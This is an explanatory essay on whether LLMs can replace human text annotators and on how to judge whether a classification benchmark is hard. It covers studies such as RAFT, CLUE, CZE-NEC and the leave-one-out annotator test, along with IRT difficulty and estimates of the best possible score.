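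Keeping only the texts on which both trained annotators agreed also rules out comparing their accuracy with ChatGPT's. Their agreement defines the gold label, so both annotators match it every time.

The paper compares ChatGPT with trained annotators on consistency. Two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label to 91% of the texts at the default setting and 97% at a less random one, while two trained annotators agreed on 79%. But agreement between runs doesn't show that the labels are correct, since a program that always answered "relevant" would score 100%.

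ChatGPT's accuracy was sometimes modest. On the relevance task, which has two labels, it labeled 70% of the main set of tweets correctly and 59% of the tweets from 2023.

Newer models do much better on the same material. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, gave 3,962 of the tweets to eight LLMs, most of them small and cheap. Putting 1,000 tweets in a single prompt made most models less accurate, but the six from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba still stayed above 83% on relevance. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because Pipal and colleagues included solved examples in the prompt and kept the tweets on which the trained annotators had first disagreed.

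They also found that several models named a tweet's topic more accurately when many tweets shared a prompt. They suggest that seeing the tweets together may show a model how common each topic is. If so, a prompted LLM can learn something about label proportions without any gold labels.

### Crowd workers, students and experts

Whether a model outperforms people can depend on which people are tested. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested people on whether "they" refers to one person or several. Crowd workers who described themselves as experts in English got 68.5% right, and other crowd workers got 69.0%. Local students got 80.8%, even though the crowd workers were native speakers and the students were not. A model that scored 75% would outperform both groups of crowd workers but not the students.

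Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, compared LLMs with more careful readers. They took one yes/no labelling task, such as deciding whether a text is about taxes, from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per task. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled the texts without discussing them. Thirteen LLMs released between May 2024 and April 2026 received the same instructions.

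The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that, like kappa, corrects for chance. It leaves out the oldest model, Mistral 7B, which did worse than the rest.

| | Seven tasks on which the researchers agreed more | Seven tasks on which they agreed less |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers with each other | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Twelve LLMs with the researchers | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |

If an LLM's errors are independent of the researchers' errors, and it agrees with them as often as they agree with each other, it is about as accurate as one researcher. A majority vote of the three would probably still be more accurate. On the tasks in the right-hand column, the LLMs agreed with the researchers slightly more than the researchers agreed with each other. A model that consistently picks the likelier label would produce this pattern.

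Nakamura and colleagues also recruited 165 crowd workers, who agreed with the researchers much less than the LLMs did. Each worker labelled only 20 texts, and half of these were the ones on which the LLMs disagreed most.

The design may have favoured the LLMs. The researchers had no training on the tasks, and they acknowledge that a trained team would probably have agreed more. GPT-5.5 also helped write the instructions, which may have made them easier for other LLMs to follow. However, the main findings held when Nakamura and colleagues repeated the analysis with the original, more detailed instructions from three papers.

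They also tested the effect of stating the label conventions in the instructions. For one task with low agreement, they added clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Agreement among the researchers rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several LLMs reached agreement of 0.54 to 0.64 with the researchers. The original instructions had left both people and LLMs to infer the same unstated rules. Two of the smallest models did worse with the longer instructions.

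Few studies compare LLMs with subject experts. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) had experts and LLMs answer questions about 24 research papers on how microbes might cause cancer. The researchers counted each LLM as an extra expert and measured how much agreement changed. Adding GPT-5 did not change agreement, while adding Gemini 2.5 Pro lowered it significantly. With 24 papers, the study could have missed a small drop for GPT-5.

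In the same study, the LLMs agreed with each other more than the experts did. If this is partly because they make the same mistakes, a vote among several LLMs won't correct those mistakes.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

El Assadi and colleagues, who built HUME, gave nine LLMs the same texts and instructions as their human annotators. On the seven classification datasets, people averaged 79.1 and the best LLM, GPT-5, averaged 78.9. A single answer on one dataset changes either average by about 0.3 points, so the result is a tie.

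The LLMs did worse at ranking search results, where the best LLM scored 78.0 and people scored 88.3. The annotators agreed well with each other on these tasks, so careless annotators or unclear labels are unlikely to explain the gap.

*CzechTopic* (Kostelník, Hradiš and Dočekal, 2026) tested LLMs on 525 excerpts from historical Czech books and periodicals. The annotators defined 363 topics, each with a short name and description. Given a topic and an excerpt, an annotator or LLM had to decide whether the topic was present and mark the words that expressed it. Kostelník and colleagues scored each annotator against every other annotator and averaged the results. They scored the LLMs against the same annotators in the same way, so the human baseline did not benefit from a majority vote.

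| | F1 for finding the topic | F1 for marking the words |
|---|---|---|
| Average of five annotators | 83.2 | 68.7 |
| Lowest-scoring annotator | 80.3 | 66.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.6 | 61.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 62.4 | 47.4 |

GPT-5.2 did about as well as the weakest of the five annotators at finding topics, but worse than all five at marking the words. It assigned topics too freely. It found 94.2% of the topics that annotators had marked, compared with 86.7% for people, but only 76.1% of the topics it assigned were right, compared with 85.7% for people.

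The annotators had detailed guidelines and met regularly to discuss unclear cases, so they probably shared conventions that the LLMs lacked. They also agreed with each other slightly more than with the person who had defined the topic, which suggests that the written descriptions were incomplete.

*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (Haman, 2026) introduced ContentBench, a benchmark of 1,000 short posts about academic research in five categories, including genuine praise and sarcastic criticism. Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, the best of 59 low-cost models, matched the gold labels on 99.8% of the posts.

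ContentBench has no human baseline, and its gold labels come from other LLMs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the posts. Haman kept only the posts that these two models and Claude Opus 4.1 labeled the same way, then manually checked each label against its post. The scores therefore measure how often cheap models agree with expensive ones on posts with a clear answer. Haman acknowledges that they don't show that LLMs match trained human annotators.

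ContentBench is more useful for comparing generations of models. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 79.6% on the half of the benchmark in which all categories are equally common, while the best cheap models of September 2025 scored 97% to 99% overall. Many models still struggled with sarcasm. Only 11 of the 59 models recognised it in a post that gushed over a study in which exam scores rose by 0.8 points out of 100. Haman suggests that conclusions from studies of GPT-3.5 Turbo may no longer hold.

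Models have improved again since these benchmarks appeared. Desai and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon could name the company behind an AI-written text with about 98% accuracy, almost as reliably as Fable 5.2. They did not test people, but the annotators in M4GT-Bench did no better than chance on a similar task in 2024. The newest models also make systematic errors. Fable 5.2 attributed nearly every text by the Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 to Claude, probably because it had learned the style of older models in pretraining and had seen little or nothing by these two.

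### A test for replacing an annotator

Calderon and colleagues designed their leave-one-out test to decide whether an LLM can replace an annotator when a project has no gold labels. The steps are:

1. Have at least three annotators label the same random sample of 50 to 100 texts, and have the LLM label it too.
2. Leave out one annotator. For each text, compare the share of the remaining annotators that the LLM matches with the share that the left-out person matches.
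3. Calculate ρf, the share of texts on which the LLM does at least as well as the person, and ρh, the share on which the person does at least as well as the LLM. Ties count towards both.
4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρf is significantly higher than ρh − ε. The allowance ε reflects the fact that LLM labels are cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
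5. Repeat this for every annotator, and adjust the results for having run several tests.
6. Calculate the winning rate, the share of annotators that the LLM beat. It passes if this is at least 0.5.

The test statistic in step 4 is:

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d is ρh − ρf, n is the number of texts, and s is the standard deviation of the difference across texts. Each text counts as 1 if the person did better, −1 if the LLM did better and 0 for a tie. A strongly negative t favours the LLM.

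Suppose three trained annotators, Anna, Ben and Clara, label 100 tweets as relevant or irrelevant. On 12 tweets, all three choose the same label and the LLM chooses the other, so each annotator does better than the LLM. The LLM does better than an annotator when its label matches the other two annotators' and that annotator's doesn't. This happens on 2 tweets for Anna, 7 for Ben and 15 for Clara.

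| Left out | LLM better | Person better | d | t with ε = 0.15 | p-value | LLM wins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 12 | 0.10 | −1.38 | 0.085 | No |
| Ben | 7 | 12 | 0.05 | −2.30 | 0.012 | Yes |
| Clara | 15 | 12 | −0.03 | −3.45 | 0.0004 | Yes |

The wins over Ben and Clara remain significant after the adjustment for several tests, so the winning rate is two out of three and the LLM passes. But it matched the group less well than Anna or Ben did, and it beat Ben only because of the allowance. With ε set to 0, it would not significantly beat anyone. Passing therefore means the LLM is good enough to justify the savings, which is a weaker claim than that it labels better than people. For the stronger claim, Calderon and colleagues recommend setting ε to 0 and using gold labels.

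They also suggest averaging ρf over the annotators to compare one LLM with another. In the example this average is 88%, which looks high because ties count as successes. The average of ρh, the same measure for the people, is 92%.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six LLMs from 2024, such as GPT-4o. At least one LLM passed on nine of the datasets, though on one of these none passed without four solved examples in the prompt. They warn that a researcher could make an LLM pass by choosing weak annotators, and recommend always reporting how well the annotators agree.

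### How much results vary by task

Omar and colleagues tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with their own version of the test, which doesn't need the same people to label every item. Their study covered 18 LLMs and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the LLMs passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Counting each LLM's best prompt raised this to 95, but choosing the prompt after seeing the results favours the LLMs.

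Results depended heavily on the dataset. On restaurant reviews, all 11 LLMs passed, and replacing one of three people's labels with an LLM's raised agreement from 0.72 to as much as 0.79. On the Loneliness dataset, people agreed almost perfectly, at 0.90, but agreement fell to 0.61 or lower with any of the LLMs. Because people agreed so well on Loneliness, ambiguous texts can't explain the LLMs' failure there.

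Passing the test means little when human annotators barely agree. In simulations, an LLM that labelled at random never passed when human agreement was above 0.1, but began to pass below that level. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2.

One set of photographs had known answers, so the test could be checked against them. The average person was 94% accurate on these photographs. Eight of the nine combinations of LLM and prompt that were at least this accurate passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

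Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, found a similar spread with GPT-4. They had it repeat 27 yes/no labelling tasks from 11 published social science datasets. The datasets were behind passwords or came directly from their creators, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorised them. The median F1 was 0.71, but scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.97 across tasks. On nine tasks, GPT-4 missed more than half of the texts that should have had the label, applied the label wrongly more often than correctly, or both.

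GPT-4's success on one task did not predict its success on another, even with the same texts. On one set of political speeches, its F1 was 0.81 for one task and 0.26 for another. Like GPT-5.2 on the Czech topics, GPT-4 tended to apply labels too often, and its recall exceeded its precision on 20 of the 27 tasks. BERT models beat GPT-4 when they had enough human-labelled examples to train on, probably in part because they could learn the labelling conventions.

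Pangakis and Wolken treated the original human labels as correct, so some of GPT-4's apparent errors may be mistakes in those labels. Nakamura and colleagues argue that researchers should not assume the person is right whenever a person and an LLM disagree. But researchers still need human labels for their own task to find these disagreements, because they can't find them from average results on other tasks.

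Pangakis and Wolken recommend checking a model's labels against human labels on every new task. They used 250 human-labelled texts to improve the prompt and a separate 1,000 to measure the result, because a prompt tuned on a set of texts will score better on those texts than on others. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 texts were often enough for their test, though a task with a rare label needs more.

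To save effort, Nakamura and colleagues suggest starting with a small random sample and then having people read mainly the texts on which several LLMs disagree. The random sample is still needed because mistakes that all the LLMs make would not show up as disagreements.

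## What would show that a benchmark is genuinely hard?

Benchmark makers who report a low human score usually want to show that their task is hard. "Hard" can mean at least four things, and each needs different evidence.

| Meaning of "hard" | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Untrained people do badly | Scores of people who get little more than instructions |
| Experts do badly | Scores of people who know the subject and have practised the task |
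| Current models do badly | Scores of the best models available at the time |
| Success requires the ability that the benchmark is meant to test | Low scores for systems that clearly lack the ability |

A task can be hard for some people or models and easy for others. Most readers can only guess whether an article is AI-written, while people who often write with LLMs are almost always right. In CLUE, people scored 96 on multiple-choice Chinese reading questions, but the best of nine models scored only 73.28. People found it hard to sort the darknet texts into legal and illegal, yet a classifier that counted only parts of speech did almost as well as BERT on the drug pages, so the task did not require any understanding of crime.

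### RAFT and the role of expertise

*RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark of 11 classification tasks with practical uses, such as finding unfair clauses in terms of service. Each task comes with instructions and 50 randomly chosen labelled examples, about as many as users of a real classification tool were willing to label. The metric is macro-F1.

The human baseline came from workers on the crowdsourcing platform Surge. Candidates qualified by labelling at least 10 of 20 training texts, with the other 30 as reference, and reaching the median accuracy. Five workers then labelled each of 100 random test texts per task, and their most common answer was used, with ties broken at random. The workers could search the web and consult all 50 examples, and the instructions told them to trust the examples in case of conflict. Unlike the CZE-NEC annotators, they had the same labelled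 examples as the models, so unfamiliar label conventions are less likely to explain a low score.

| Task | Needs expertise, according to Alex and colleagues | Always the commonest label | Word-count classifier | GPT-3 | People | T-Few (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects of drugs | Yes | 44.6 | 54.3 | 68.6 | 83.0 | 80.4 |
| Bank customers' questions (77 classes) | No | 0.0 | 2.3 | 29.9 | 60.7 | 69.5 |
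| Harmful uses of research | No | 35.3 | 62.6 | 67.9 | 85.7 | 83.3 |
| Reading level of an article | No | 16.4 | 47.5 | 43.1 | 64.6 | 67.6 |
| Court statements that overrule a precedent | Yes | 33.7 | 83.8 | 93.7 | 91.7 | 95.0 |
| Type of organisation | No | 27.1 | 45.5 | 76.9 | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| Screening papers for a review | No | 49.3 | 50.6 | 51.6 | 46.8 | 50.8 |
| AI safety research | Yes | 34.4 | 55.6 | 65.6 | 60.9 | 73.6 |
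| Unfair terms of service | Yes | 47.1 | 56.0 | 57.4 | 62.7 | 75.0 |
| Hateful tweets | No | 36.6 | 44.3 | 52.6 | 72.2 | 58.6 |
| Complaints in tweets | No | 39.1 | 62.5 | 82.1 | 89.7 | 87.9 |
| Average | | 33.1 | 51.4 | 62.7 | 73.5 | 75.8 |

People beat GPT-3 on eight of the 11 tasks, but by a wide margin on only one of the four that Alex and colleagues thought needed expertise. The crowd workers scored highest on recognising when a court statement cancels a precedent, although that seems to require legal training. A classifier that only counted words and phrases reached 83.8 on the same task, so most of the answers can probably be identified from the wording alone.

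The AI safety and terms-of-service tasks look hard for crowd workers. It is unknown whether they are hard for experts, because Alex and colleagues tested none. They called for stronger human baselines, for example from someone with legal training.

On review screening, people scored 46.8, less than the 49.3 for always answering "not included", but this is not clear evidence that the papers are hard to judge. The 49.3 implies that only about 3% of the papers belong in the review. Alex and colleagues skipped the qualification round and used 200 texts because the classes were so unequal, but those texts probably included only five or six relevant papers. If there were six, the workers would have scored 46.8 by missing all of them and wrongly including 18 others. *TART* (2023) points out that the 50 training examples include no relevant papers, so the workers had never seen one.

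*Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (2022) introduced T-Few, the first model to beat RAFT's human average. T-Few fine-tunes a small set of added weights in an 11-billion-parameter model, which takes about half an hour on one graphics processor. Alex and colleagues had expected beating the crowd workers to require "substantial advances in model performance", and T-Few did so about a year later.

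If each human score has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is plausible for macro-F1 on 100 texts, the average of 11 scores has a standard error of about 1.4 points. T-Few's lead of 2.3 points could then be due to which texts the workers happened to label. *Automated Few-shot Classification with Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2023) reported a clearer lead, with a similar method using handwritten prompts scoring 77.3. That model reached 68.7 on review screening, so it was possible to beat the crowd there too.

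Averages can also hide mixed results. SetFit, a smaller model from *Efficient Few-Shot Learning Without Prompts* (2022), beat people on more than half of the tasks, but its average score of 71.3 was lower than theirs.

The newest models have no official RAFT scores. *PETapter* (2024) notes that the leaderboard had been under maintenance for some time, and the Hugging Face page of Ought, the nonprofit that hosts it, lists it with a runtime error. Most of the test labels are also public, so a current LLM may have seen them in pretraining.

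### Difficulty measured from models' answers

Much of the work from 2026 defines difficulty by how models perform, with no people involved. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) explains two measures from educational testing. Item difficulty is the share of respondents who answer a question correctly, and item discrimination is how well the question separates strong respondents from weak ones.

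Item response theory (IRT) places questions and respondents on a single scale. In its simplest form, the chance that a model with ability θ answers a question of difficulty b correctly is:

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance of a correct answer, p, is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 95% when ability is 3 points higher. A question gives the most information about a model when p is near 50%. In this version of the theory, the information is p(1 − p), which falls from 0.25 at 50% to about 0.05 at 95%.

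In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) apply the same idea to whole benchmarks. In their model, a question is most useful when its difficulty matches the ability of the best current systems, and it loses value as those systems improve or as the question leaks into training data. A claim that a benchmark is hard for models should therefore include the date of the test results.

IRT difficulty is at least partly related to what people find hard. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that the Easy2Hard-Bench team found its IRT values agreed more closely than GPT-4's ratings with people's judgements of which of two questions was harder.

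A difficulty value doesn't explain what makes a question hard. *What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) tries to find out by giving an LLM a group of harder questions and a group of easier ones and asking it to propose properties that distinguish them.

Rankings of benchmark quality do not measure difficulty. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) ranks Humanity's Last Exam first and SWE-Lancer second, although SWE-Lancer scores much higher for separating models (0.998 against 0.661). Humanity's Last Exam scores far higher for how widely it is used.

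IRT values also don't separate hard questions from questions with wrong answer keys, because good models fail both. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a manual check of questions that an IRT analysis had flagged. Some labels followed the rule used to build the dataset even though another answer was better, and some errors came from older datasets. Other questions had no single best answer, sometimes because the answer depended on a convention.

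### CLUE and difficulty by construction

Xu and colleagues deliberately made two of CLUE's tasks harder by removing easy texts. They divided the TNEWS titles and the IFLYTEK app descriptions into four parts, then used ALBERT-tiny to find the easy texts in each part after fine-tuning it on the other three. ALBERT-tiny has about a twentieth of the parameters of the standard BERT model. To make the procedure work for IFLYTEK, they first dropped the categories with fewer than 10 examples, which cut the number of categories from 126 to 119. They split the texts into training, development and test sets only after filtering, at least for TNEWS.

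The filter removes texts that a small model can classify from obvious words, so the remaining texts should require more understanding. But a small model also gets a text wrong when its label is wrong or when two labels fit equally well, so the filter tends to keep those texts too.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on 50,000 ImageNet photographs that people had relabelled. Of the original labels, 11.1% were wrong. The share was 28% among photographs that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61% among those that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Only 11% of this last group were correctly labelled photographs of a single object, which are the hard examples a benchmark maker would want.

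Guo's formula for the share of wrong labels after filtering is πc/f, where π is the share before filtering, c is the share of wrongly labelled items that survive, and f is the share of all items that survive. Suppose 5% of 10,000 news titles have wrong labels, and the filter removes half of the correctly labelled titles but only a tenth of the wrongly labelled ones. That leaves 4,750 correct and 450 wrong labels, so the share of wrong labels rises to 8.7%. A perfect reader's score would fall from 95% to about 91%.

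These figures are invented, and Guo's come from images, but the problem probably affects text as well. Guo cites evidence that language datasets filtered in a similar way tend to keep examples on which annotators agree less. A manual check can help. For ImageNet-A, another set of photographs that a classifier got wrong, people selected clear images after the filtering, and Guo estimates that 10% of its labels are wrong, no more than in ImageNet.

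TNEWS was the lowest-scoring task for most of the models Xu and colleagues tested, and people got only 71% right. Xu and colleagues suggest that many titles fit several categories, while only one counts as correct. Their filter probably increased the share of such titles, so part of the difficulty comes from how they built the task. They could measure the effect by asking the same annotators to label 100 of the titles the filter removed.

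Filtering also doesn't guarantee that a task separates good models from bad ones. The nine models in CLUE scored between 53 and 59 on TNEWS, a range of about 6 points. Their scores ranged over 13 points on OCNLI, an inference task that did not go through this filter.

### What a human score cannot replace

Several other reference points are needed to interpret a model's score, and a human score is no substitute for them.

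Human scores are easier to interpret next to chance level. On RAFT's review screening task, humans scored 46.8, which is lower than the 49.3 for always giving the most common answer.

A keyword classifier, a simple model that counts words, shows how much of a task requires no understanding. Kydlíček and Libovický included one in CZE-NEC because they reasoned that a high score would mean spotting typical words was enough. A low score is weaker evidence that the task requires understanding, because a transformer that beats the keyword classifier may have understood the articles better or may have picked up subtler habits of style.

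Only a score from someone who has practised with the gold labels, or who knows the subject well, can show whether a task is hard for experts. Neither RAFT nor CZE-NEC has such a score.

A benchmark is harder if it tests models on texts from a different time or source than their training data. A model can do very well on texts that resemble its training data and fail on others, as the classifier in M4GT-Bench did on scientific abstracts. CZE-NEC tests models on later articles than those they trained on, which is a good safeguard, but all the articles come from the same six sites. For the category task, researchers could train models on five sites and test them on the sixth.

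A modest score suggests that a benchmark is hard only if the labels allow a much higher one. If the labels limit every system to 75, a model that scores 72 has almost solved the task.

### How to estimate the best possible score

The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve on a task. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) describes it as the average uncertainty of the labels. A classifier cannot score 100 when readers interpret a text differently, when some gold labels are wrong, or when the text lacks the information needed to choose the label.

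When labels depend on judgment, researchers can estimate the unavoidable error from how annotators' answers divide. If the gold label comes from one randomly chosen annotator, the unavoidable error on a text is one minus the share of annotators who choose the most common label. A model can match annotators more often than they match each other, so agreement between annotators is not the upper limit on a model's accuracy.

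The calculation needs many annotators per text. For example, 50% of readers would label the shop worker's tweet sadness, 30% anger and 20% surprise, so the best possible accuracy on it is 50%. With only three annotators, the most popular label would get 66% of the votes on average, because small groups agree by luck. The limit would then appear 16 points too high.

Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, tested how much estimates of unavoidable error depend on the method used, using GoEmotions, which has about 3.4 annotators per comment. For seven broad emotions, the estimates ranged from 25.8% to 39.1%, so the best possible accuracy could be between 61% and 74%. Careless annotators add uncertainty because they make comments look more ambiguous than they are.

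Inoshita then estimated that this unavoidable error made up between 38% and 103% of a typical classifier's error, depending on the method. The top figure is impossible, since no classifier can make fewer errors than the unavoidable minimum. The only conclusion that held up under all of Inoshita's checks was that at least about 33% of the classifier's error was unavoidable. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error* reports a similar problem in image classification, where an earlier method put the Bayes error above the error rate that a real model had already achieved.

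Another approach is to check a sample of the gold labels. *TamilEOT* has two sources of labels for each test clip, and they agree on 62.3% of the clips. An estimated 99.3% of the labels are right where the sources agree, and 93.5% where they disagree. The weighted average gives the limit of 97.1%. Checking the disputed clips separately is useful because most of the errors are there.

Researchers can also correct the labels so that a perfect score is possible. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) relabelled parts of 15 benchmarks that developers had largely stopped using because scores were so high. On most of them, wrong or ambiguous labels accounted for more than half of the models' apparent failures. But on most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model tested got a perfect score, so the labelling errors had been hiding a few real mistakes.

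For metadata labels, disagreement between readers can't be used to estimate the highest accuracy any system could reach. Four people may be unable to tell which site published an article even if the text contains enough information to identify it. The best model's score gives a lower bound on that accuracy, and texts that fit several labels equally well give an upper bound. If 15 of 100 articles were agency reports that two sites had each published almost word for word, no system could get more than about half of those 15 right on average, which would limit accuracy to about 92.5%.

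### Is CZE-NEC hard?

Kydlíček and Libovický wanted harder tests for Czech language models, which researchers had often evaluated on sentiment or on the topics of articles from a single site. They concluded from their annotators' low scores and low agreement that their tasks are challenging. Those results show that not every literate Czech speaker can do the tasks easily. The model results strengthen their case. The keyword classifier did much worse than the transformers on all four tasks, and scores rose with more training data, so the tasks separate weaker models from stronger ones.

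However, most of this evidence comes from the models. If low human scores were a good measure of difficulty, the tasks that were hardest for people should also have been hardest for the model. The macro-F1 scores in the table are rescaled so that 0 is the best score from guessing and 100 is perfect. The human scores come from the 100 articles, and the other scores come from the full test set.

| Task | Keyword classifier, macro-F1 | Best model, macro-F1 | People, adjusted | Keyword classifier, adjusted | Best model, adjusted |
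|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 37.27 | 71.04 | 12 | 25 | 65 |
| Category | 32.77 | 56.06 | 38 | 30 | 54 |
| Author gender | 44.06 | 51.94 | 25 | 16 | 28 |
| Weekday | 18.34 | 29.68 | −1 | 5 | 18 |

In CZE-NEC, people did best on the category task, while the model did best on the source task, where people scored close to chance. The weekday task was the hardest for both, but the rankings otherwise differ. A low human score on one of these tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how hard the task is for a model.

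**Source** is hard for people who don't know the sites' habits. Its difficulty for an editor or a devoted reader of all six sites is unknown. It was the easiest of the four tasks for the model, which got 80% of the 100 articles right, so the texts contain enough information for a high score. The task probably tests knowledge of house style and local coverage more than understanding.

Measured difficulty also depends on the choice of articles, so a single difficulty figure for this task would be misleading. RobeCzech, trained on 50,000 articles, had a macro-F1 of 59.48 on the full test set but 75.12 on 10,000 test articles with complete labels. Kydlíček and Libovický could not explain the difference.

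**Category** comes closest to testing ordinary reading, and the annotators did reasonably well on it. The task looks harder by their macro-F1 of 40.26 than by their accuracy of 61%. Some of the remaining difficulty comes from overlapping categories, which careful reading cannot resolve. A person trained on the merging rules would probably score higher, but a model could do better still by also learning how each site files its stories.

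Nobody should expect a high score on predicting author gender, since an article's text usually gives few clues to who wrote it. A low score is even reassuring here. It reflects a lack of information, so it doesn't show that the task is a challenging test of skill.

The weekday task is hard for everyone tested. Kydlíček and Libovický expected this because they saw no obvious way to do it. The best possible score is unknown, but it is probably well above 29.68, since RobeCzech scored much higher when trained on all the training articles than on 50,000.

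Researchers could test whether the weekday task is hard or mostly impossible by separating the articles that name a day, as in "the minister said on Monday", from those that don't. If people and models did well on the first group and stayed near chance on the second, the low scores would mean that most articles don't contain the answer.
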